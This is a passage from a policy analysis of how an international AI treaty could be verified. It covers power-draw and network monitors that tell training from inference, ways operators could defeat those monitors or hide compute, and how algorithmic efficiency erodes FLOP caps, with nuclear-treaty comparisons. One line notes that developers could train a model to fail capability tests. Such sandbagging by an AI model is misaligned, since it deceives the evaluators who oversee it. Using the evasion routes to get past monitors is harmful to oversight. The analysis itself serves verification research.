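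These results are good for such a simple instrument, but they depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part is based on published measurements, while Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

Large batches of inference can also have a rhythm similar to the one the program detects, and so can a chip's own power management. The bigger problem for a cap on training runs is that the program can't measure a run's size. If an agreement allows small runs, they may trigger the same alarm as a forbidden one.

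### Comparing a chip with its declaration

Inspectors can record a chip while it does permitted work and then watch for anything different, without learning what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small model of 168 million weights, using 23.4 hours of recorded current. In the main test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

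It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. If every chip at a site of 100,000 raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. Kimpson didn't test the method on several chips at once.

The method also depends on good recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle state out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so inspectors would at least have noticed the mistake. It was more dangerous to use idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but not to build the program's model of normal work. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no false alarms during permitted work that might have alerted inspectors to the mistake. Kimpson recommends that inspectors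 witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works.

He also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings. One labelled every recording of declared prompt-reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of them but missed one hidden training run completely. The two studies used different models and sampling rates, so this isn't a fair ranking of the methods, but inspectors would meet much larger differences between real data centres.

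An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. He compares it to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards, which leads to questions and further checks but doesn't establish a violation.

### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, explain the reasoning with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group of chips has to send and receive a calculated change for every weight in every cycle. At two bytes per weight, that is 1.34 terabytes in each direction. If a cycle takes ten seconds, the traffic comes to

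**2 × 1.34 × 10^12 ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second.**

During inference, only the text of questions and answers has to enter and leave a group of chips. At 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips needs a bandwidth of about 1.4 million bytes per second. Training needs nearly 200,000 times as much.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether network traffic can distinguish training from inference, using two servers with two A100s each, in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. In one comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second. They propose limiting this traffic to 1 megabyte per second. At that speed, one exchange of weight updates for DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days in each direction. The one attempt at evasion they tested still produced bursts of 150 to 200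 megabytes per second.

The limit would interfere with some permitted inference. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 18 days to load, so inspectors would have to allow an exception for loading models, perhaps by checking the model on a server they trust before it goes to the chips. Image generation also came close to the limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second with only one request every two seconds, so a busier image service would need a higher limit. Text and short videos used less bandwidth.

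The prototype used four chips, but one copy of a model at a production site may occupy dozens. The limit would then have to apply at the boundary of each group of chips instead of each server, and it would not prevent training inside a group. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, 72 H100-equivalents could complete 10^23 FLOP in 40 days and 10^24 in about 13 months. The prototype also measures traffic with software on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin admit that an operator could trivially fool this software, so a real limit would need separate hardware.

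### The problem of reinforcement learning

All these methods work best when training and inference are separate, but reinforcement learning mixes them. Generating the model's attempts at each task is inference, and it can take up a large part of the computation.

During reinforcement learning, chips run inference to produce the model's attempts, so their power draw and network traffic look like inference. Even a perfect classifier would therefore label much of the run as inference. None of the experiments lists reinforcement learning among its test workloads, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would prevent it. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning for some of their largest improvements. Governments would also have to decide whether the attempts count towards a cap on training FLOP.

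One remaining difference is that a company serving customers can use the same approved model for months, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights. To use that difference, inspectors have to check which model produced an answer.

### Re-running a sample of the work

They can do this with the replay that Rinberg and colleagues designed against the theft of weights, using a random sample of the logged requests. If a share f of the logged answers came from another model, a sample of n answers contains at least one of them with probability

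**1 − (1 − f)^n.**

If 1 percent of answers would fail the check, repeating 300 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that fails. For answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, this takes an eight-chip server only about ten seconds of arithmetic, not counting time spent waiting for memory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests re-running random segments of declared training in the same way, and running further tests to catch faked records. The work would take place on a small cluster that both sides guard. Inspectors would supply and secure the chips, and the operator would control what information leaves the room.

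Inspectors can't find unlogged work by repeating the logged work. They also have to add up the computation that the declared work required and compare the total with what the chips did. Inspectors in South Africa calculated a similar balance for uranium, and in both cases the margin of error limits what the comparison can show.

Small errors matter because there are so many chips. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and the use of 1 percent of them is unexplained, those 10,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek V4 Pro's main training run in 27 days.

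Power meters alone leave a much larger error. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that one operation on an A100 used from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. The same electricity can therefore power very different amounts of computation. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the chip performs some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule they constructed still hid at least 41 percent.

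The bound fell to 5.9 percent in the most restricted case, which includes letting inspectors re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed. Whether 5.9 percent is good enough depends on the cap. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same share of unexplained computation could reach 10^24 FLOP in two days but would need more than five years to reach 10^27. That would make a cap near 10^24 FLOP unenforceable at such a site but do little to weaken a cap near 10^27.

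### Instruments that both sides accept

No single method is reliable enough yet, which is an argument for using several at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of its work | Weak hardware security, and existing chips may need replacing |
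| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power and other readings with re-run work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
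| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Governments could start fairly soon with the three layers that rely on people. The three technical layers can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Protected records inside the chip would reveal the most, but such features have a discouraging history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

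If the available methods can't give enough assurance, inspectors can insist that the operator switch the chips off. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires this, with inspectors or approved devices continually confirming that the chips stay off. Power meters are well suited to this, since even an idle A100 drew at least 63 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' tests. Because operators could lose all use of their hardware, they have a strong reason to accept intrusive instruments instead.

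A current probe or network tap can be installed in a data centre only with the operator's permission, whereas seismic stations abroad need no permission from the testing state. Even the on-site measurements of 1988 only helped the United States and the Soviet Union interpret readings that each could already collect from abroad, and AI inspectors would have no such readings.

Both sides would also have to trust the instruments. Inspectors need to know that the operator hasn't tampered with them, and the operator needs to know that they contain no hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends simple, published designs that are the same for every party. Each side could scan the devices, dismantle a random sample, and limit how much data they send out. A precise instrument can still expose secrets. Researchers have already used chips' magnetic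 emissions to work out the structure of the models running on them. An operator would have good reason to prefer a site meter that takes two readings a second over probes that take millions on every chip.

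## Does a compute threshold keep its meaning as algorithms improve?

Even if inspectors could measure every training run exactly, a fixed cap on the compute used per run would weaken over time. A kiloton of TNT equivalent is 4.184 × 10^12 joules, so a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as in 1974. A FLOP is also a fixed amount of arithmetic, but governments limit it as a proxy for capability, because more training computation generally produces a more capable model. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

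Some laws already set fixed FLOP thresholds. Rahman lists the EU AI Act, which requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, which sets transparency rules for developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually express the improvement as a yearly factor. If the factor is 3, a developer will need a third as many FLOP next year to match a model trained today.

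*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the usual starting point, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 3 a year. The data span 2012 to 2023 and cover only the main training run, so they leave out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

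Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.**

Here k is how strongly capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. The central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the computation needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

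The weak point is k. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes with the same algorithms and data, and they found only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

A simpler method is to choose a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through the points. Aaron Scher of MIRI did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across capability levels, and by about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. He guessed that the factor for the following year would be 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

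Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such speeds are possible. According to Scher, the smaller Qwen3 model outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 40 in a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that others have already reached. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, in which a small language model kept 97 percent of a larger one's capability with 3 percent of the training computation. That 3 percent excludes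 the computation used to train the larger model.

The line-drawing method is also sensitive to individual models. At one capability level, Scher's line implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, the factor would be 5^12, or about 244 million. Most of the fivefold gap probably reflects how inefficiently xAI trained Grok 4.

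How important algorithms look also depends on the capability level chosen. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that they look more important at a higher level, because early models might have needed an enormous amount of computation to reach it.

A commenter on Scher's post argued that he had overestimated catch-up because newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, some have probably seen the test questions, and many use extra computation when they answer, which the training total doesn't include. The commenter still expected the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year, compared with Scher's forecast of 20-fold. They disagree more about what the number means than about its size. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an estimate of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold, and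 notes that this guess might change from day to day.

The catch-up rate is the relevant measure when a cap is meant to stop others from reproducing an existing dangerous model. If nobody has built such a model, developers have no stronger model to learn from, so a slower rate is more plausible.

### How quickly a cap erodes

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C₀ FLOP today will need

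**C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t**

after t years. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The table shows how long it takes before the capability that such a run buys today needs only 10^24 FLOP, the highest threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The last column starts with a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today and gives the amount that would produce an equally capable one in two years.

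| Yearly factor | Basis | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Assumption for a world that restricts research | 11 years | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 3 | Main training runs, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 | Combined capability scale | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 16 | Catch-up, median | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 |

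At the two fastest rates, the values in the last column are below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which the draft requires neither approval nor monitoring. Sixteen H100-equivalents, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a week and 2.8 × 10^20 in about 12 hours.

Something similar has already happened at a low level of capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computation needed to score 15 percent on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft's rules would have required approval and inspectors for the earlier model but neither for the later one.

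Mertens and colleagues also found that a FLOP count is a poor guide to capability even at a single point in time. Some developers of smaller models got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others. Within one company, after adjusting for release date, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth. Two developers just under the same cap may therefore produce models with very different capabilities.

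The formula assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They could explain less than a 100-fold efficiency gain at small scale, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design used in almost all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they aimed for better performance, which takes more computation.

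If this is right, part of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and a cap would slow the progress that weakens the cap. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to 10^23. They also left out post-training. The 50-fold fall found by Mertens and colleagues is the better guide to a treaty's first years, because it happened between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, where many permitted runs would take place.

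### Gains that the FLOP count misses

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Epoch AI cites earlier work in which a single technique typically gave the same improvement as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. For the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the equivalent multiple was roughly 10 on some science and mathematics tests. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training restricts techniques that use a lot of compute, but not methods that need no training, such as better instructions or software that lets a model use other programs.

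Developers can also get around the cap by using more compute at inference. A reasoning model can write a million tokens of working before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. A million tokens from a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro take about 10^17 FLOP. Ten million tasks of that length would need about 10^24 FLOP, as much as the largest training run the draft allows, and none of it would count towards the cap.

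Barnett notes that very heavy inference may need large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But a single harmful task can be cheap. In an experiment Scher cites, language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

Inference also comes to need less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the output of a given amount of computation on a fixed task grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This figure combines one estimate for inference with three for training, so it doesn't measure either alone. At the central rate, the same chips would do about six times as much work after two years.

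### Did a kiloton keep its military meaning?

The energy in a kiloton is constant, but its military value has changed. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4.4 tonnes and yielded about 15 kilotons. Unclassified estimates put the American W88 warhead of the late 1980s at about 360 kilograms and 475 kilotons. The W88 therefore yields nearly 400 times as much energy per kilogram, an average improvement of about 15 percent a year.

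Better aim mattered even more against hardened targets such as missile silos. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so the yield needed to destroy a silo falls with the cube of the miss distance. A missile that lands 200 metres from its target needs 1/125 of the yield of one that lands a kilometre away. A treaty limit on yield alone would have lost much of its meaning as guidance improved.

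Designers also learned to get more information from smaller tests. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would observe the 150-kiloton limit from 1976, yet the American B83 bomb entered service in 1983 with a maximum yield of about 1.2 megatons. Its designers could test it only at reduced yield, so they had to calculate how it would perform at full yield.

Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its laboratories have relied on computer simulations and on experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction. In subcritical experiments, for example, chemical explosives compress plutonium, but the amount of plutonium or the compression is too small to sustain a chain reaction. Simulations provide some of the information that tests used to provide, but they depend heavily on data from more than a thousand earlier American tests. A state that has never tested a bomb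 has no such data, so it can trust its simulations much less.

The amount of material needed for a bomb has changed too. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the IAEA's figure of 8, and critics have argued for decades that skilled designers need far less.

Nuclear limits share this weakness, but the change was much slower. At 15 percent a year, a hundredfold improvement takes 33 years, compared with 2.6 years at the central estimate by Ho and colleagues. Physics also limits how far bombs can improve, because a kilogram of plutonium releases about 18 kilotons if every atom splits. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how far the computation needed to train a dangerous model can fall. Better algorithms also reduce the need for the chips that inspectors are counting, while a better bomb design still requires plutonium or enriched uranium.

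### Lowering the cap

The obvious response is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Lowering the cap on an automatic schedule would avoid a new negotiation every year, but the parties would have to agree on a rate. If they lower it by a factor of 3 a year while efficiency improves by a factor of 16, the cap is 28 times too high after two years. With the two rates reversed, it is 28 times too low and prohibits many harmless models. A schedule with regular reviews would limit the error, but a country that benefits from the existing cap could use its veto to keep it.

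Lower caps also affect many more people. The next table uses Hyperstack's rental price of about $2 an hour per H100 and the usual 40 percent of peak speed.

| Cap (FLOP) | Rental cost of a run at the cap | H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $140 million | 29,000 |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 290 |
| 10^23 | $140,000 | 29 |
| 10^22 | $14,000 | 3 |
| 10^21 | $1,400 | 1 |

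Only a few companies can afford a run at the top of the table. A cap at 10^24 FLOP starts to affect small firms and well-funded research groups, and one at 10^22 affects university departments. A student could pay for a run of 10^21. Most of these users would be training models for tasks such as translating documents or predicting the weather, and inspectors would have to check them all or exempt them by purpose. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 drew such a distinction, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

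Satellites and electricity records are useless at the lower end of the table, where three chips draw about as much power as an electric cooker. The cluster limit would have to fall as well, since 16 unmonitored chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. Barnett acknowledges that monitoring smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive. He thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

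### Testing what models can do

Governments could also test capability directly and use FLOP only to decide which models to test. A model with strong results would fall under the rules even if its developer had used unusually little compute, and harmless models above the FLOP threshold could be exempt. This would deal with the large differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found.

However, testers can't test a model until its weights exist. They could test intermediate versions during training, but only if they already know about the run, so testing can't replace the search for hidden training runs.

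Ho and colleagues point out that test scores also depend on the instructions, the surrounding software and the amount of computation the model may use for each answer. Developers now have every reason to seek high scores, but a treaty that restricts capable models would give them a reason to seek low ones. They could train a model to fail the tests, or withhold the software that makes it useful.

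Tests are better suited to checking whether the cap needs to change. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their scale would detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Detection took two to three months under realistic conditions, which is fast enough for an annual review. But the method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none, so a treaty body would need other evidence before acting.

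### Restricting research

The remaining option is to slow algorithmic improvement itself. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some such restrictions.

Cutting the yearly factor of algorithmic progress from 6 to 1.5 would mean that the training compute needed for a given capability takes 11 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, rather than 2.6. But 1.5 is only an assumption. Rahman chose it after corresponding with the draft's authors, reasoning that a ban meant to stop progress completely would only slow it in practice.

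Such a ban would be hard to define. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains came from better training data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense. If so, the ban would have to cover people who filter web pages or write practice problems for models, and much of that work also improves ordinary products. No nuclear test ban went this far. The 1996 treaty prohibits explosions but leaves scientists free to calculate new bomb designs.

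Enforcement would rely mainly on monitoring researchers. Barnett suggests keeping track of the leading ones and interviewing them regularly. He thinks few people can currently advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to a country that refuses inspections, and governments may keep inspectors out of classified laboratories whether or not those laboratories do forbidden work. A new method can also fit into a short document, so a single leak could undo years of restraint.

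Restrictions on human researchers would matter much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could then keep accelerating without more chips or staff, and it did in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The rate of efficiency improvement alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome. His model also leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. An enforced run cap would create a shortage for training, so his result probably overstates the danger under such a cap. But the automated researchers would run on inference chips, which a run cap doesn't limit.

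## What follows from using the same chips for training and for serving customers?

Most of the chips that run finished models can also train new ones. An AI data centre resembles a uranium enrichment plant more than a missile silo, because the same machines can make a permitted product or a prohibited one.

### One chip, two jobs

Training and inference use mostly the same arithmetic, so a chip that is good at one is usually good at the other. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". That pool includes chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

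Anthropic can't freely reassign all of its compute. In 2025, cloud companies used roughly 10 percent of it to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A developer may be unable to move such capacity to research, but a government could still order the cloud company to do so.

Training needs much more memory per weight than serving does. In a common method, each weight takes 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its calculated change, and twelve for a more precise copy and running averages of past changes. At that rate, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would need 25.6 terabytes, the memory of 320 H100s, while the finished model takes 893 gigabytes. A single server therefore can't train a model this large in the usual way, but a data centre with thousands of chips has plenty of memory.

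A company that builds a site only for inference can also save money by leaving out the fast links between groups of chips that training needs, though it could add them later.

The best locations for training and inference also differ, but one remote site can do both jobs if the product is a chatbot. Training is best done at one large site with cheap electricity, while companies can spread inference over many sites near their customers. Distance matters little for a chatbot because a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back through optical fibre, while a long answer takes many seconds.

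Chips built for inference differ widely in how well they can train models. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, could only run finished models because its 8-bit whole-number arithmetic was too imprecise for training. Its 2017 successor could do both. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules on China, has about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed but reads its memory about 20 percent faster. Generating text depends mostly on memory speed, so the H20 is nearly as useful as the H100 for that, though far slower at training. Even so, a million H20s have the combined peak speed of about 150,000 H100s.

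The first chip from the American company Groq goes further, with only 230 megabytes of very fast memory. It takes almost 3,900 of them to hold DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 111,000 to hold everything needed to train it. Building the weights into the circuits themselves separates serving from training most completely. The Canadian start-up Taalas has done this with a Llama model of 8 billion weights, and nobody can load a different model onto such a chip. But DeepSeek V4 Pro has 200 times as many weights as that Llama model, and a factory would have to make new chips whenever the model changed.

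Even inference-only chips can help with training. In reinforcement learning, chips that can load new weights could generate the model's attempts at tasks while a smaller number of training chips update the weights. Chips with hard-wired weights couldn't load those updates, but they could generate training data for another model.

### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. In another analysis, Epoch AI used a figure of 40 percent for inference. For 2024, it relied on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI also used press reports for Anthropic's 2025 spending, while Tom's Hardware calculated the 2026 split from the company's own filing.

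| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 27% for paying customers and 7% for free users |

Most of these figures are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chips. The last row also counts Anthropic's internal use of Claude as research, although running a finished model is inference regardless of who uses it.

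The final training run of a new model is only part of the R&D share. The rest includes running experiments, producing artificial training data and training models that the company never releases (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A cap on the largest runs would therefore directly affect a small part of a developer's computing, and inspectors would have to find a prohibited run among many smaller ones.

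Epoch AI's central estimates of fleet size for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. If half of OpenAI's fleet served customers, that would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents.

### Reactor fuel and bomb material

A ceiling on warheads does not reduce civilian output, because no civilian industry depends on nuclear explosions, although the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred for civilian purposes such as sealing burning gas wells. A ceiling on enrichment plants could reduce it, since most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium.

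Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium has 85 percent or more, according to SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)*. An enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and uses the small difference in mass between its isotopes to split it into one stream with more uranium-235 and one with less (IEER, 2004). Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so plants connect many in sequence.

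Separative work measures how much sorting this takes. It depends on the amounts of uranium and on how far the plant changes their composition. If x is the share of uranium-235, physicists give each kilogram a value

**V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).**

Separative work is the total value of the two streams leaving the plant minus the value of the uranium that entered. When quantities are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU).

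The next table applies this to 28 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, enough for a first bomb by the IAEA's figure. It assumes the leftovers contain 0.3 percent uranium-235 after the first step and the natural 0.7 percent after the later ones.

| Step | Uranium entering | Enriched uranium produced | Separative work | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 4% | 6,790 kg | 754 kg | 3,980 SWU | 74% |
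| 4% to 20% | 754 kg | 129 kg | 950 SWU | 18% |
| 20% to 90% | 129 kg | 28 kg | 430 SWU | 8% |

Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, because it removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. Getting to 4 percent uranium-235 means removing about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms, and going on to 90 percent means removing only 167 more.

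NTI's tutorial *Nuclear 101* notes that enriching uranium to 3 to 5 percent takes much more work than going from there to 90 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. In an analysis of Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, the center calculated that making the stock had taken 55,330 separative work units (SWU) and that bringing it to 90 percent would take 564 more.

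Civilian enrichment also needs much more capacity than a small weapons programme. Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 separative work units (SWU), which could instead produce material for 18 bombs. IEER puts the capacity of production plants at a few hundred thousand to several million SWU a year. A plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year does enough separative work for a bomb in two days, though its operators would have to reconnect the machines or pass the uranium through them repeatedly.

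The 2015 nuclear agreement limited both the number of centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium, to 5,060 older machines, and the level of enrichment, to 3.67 percent. Each centrifuge could do about 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, or some 4,500 in total. That is less than a twentieth of what a large reactor needs each year but most of what a bomb needs. Iran could accept this limit partly because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor. A small country under a chip ceiling could likewise buy AI services from abroad, but a ceiling on both the United States and China would restrict the main suppliers of those services.

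Chips differ from centrifuges in ways that both help and hurt an inspector. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to make it usable in a bomb, whereas a year of answering customers' questions doesn't produce a partly trained model. An existing model's weights are closer to reactor-grade uranium, because a developer can train them further. But chips are quicker to convert from serving to training, since the operator only has to load different software. Enrichment also leaves physical evidence, while chips keep no such residue of the programs they have run. In 2023, IAEA inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at a plant where Iran had declared a maximum of 60 percent.

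### How distinguishable and how widespread?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 technologies on two dimensions to explain why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies but not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how much the military and civilian versions differ physically, how far they share a development path, where and how people use them, and how fast one can become the other. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration means that inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. The table adds AI chips to their scheme.

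| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Record of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | High | Low | Numerical limits |
| Uranium enrichment | Low | Low | Intrusive inspections |
| Warships and aircraft | High | High | Limits with restricted inspections or national intelligence |
| Biotechnology | Low | High in industry, low in armed forces | A ban without a standing inspection system |
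| AI chips | Low | High in industry, growing in armed forces | None |

Missiles were easy to distinguish from civilian rockets because underground silos looked nothing like the superpowers' civilian launch sites. AI chips score low on every part of this test. The same factories make the same chips for all users, who may share a data centre, and switching a chip from one use to another takes a change of software. Because AI chips are also highly integrated, they belong in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but can't risk what the inspectors might learn. Almost no agreements emerged for the technologies in this zone, which include drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons.

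*Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, gives a slightly more hopeful assessment and places frontier computing between silo-based missiles and biotechnology. Large clusters are visible industrial sites that depend on a concentrated supply chain. But an inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national security work. The article calls for monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected country check the data collected. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

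Where AI belongs in the scheme also depends on the type of limit. A cap on training runs applies to companies as well as armies, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a run is military. But they must distinguish training from inference and measure the size of a training run, which instruments can't yet do reliably. Under a hardware ceiling, inspectors only have to recognise and count AI chips, whatever the chips are used for. That puts AI closer to warships and aircraft in the scheme, although chips are far easier to hide.

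The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because it provides for routine inspections of civilian chemical plants even though chemistry is at least as widespread in industry as AI. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that this was possible because armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspectors learned little about the rest of their forces. The precedent will weaken if armed forces do much of their planning and intelligence work on the same chips that serve companies. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately set politics aside, so being in the dead zone makes an agreement less likely but does not rule it out.

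### The case for a run cap

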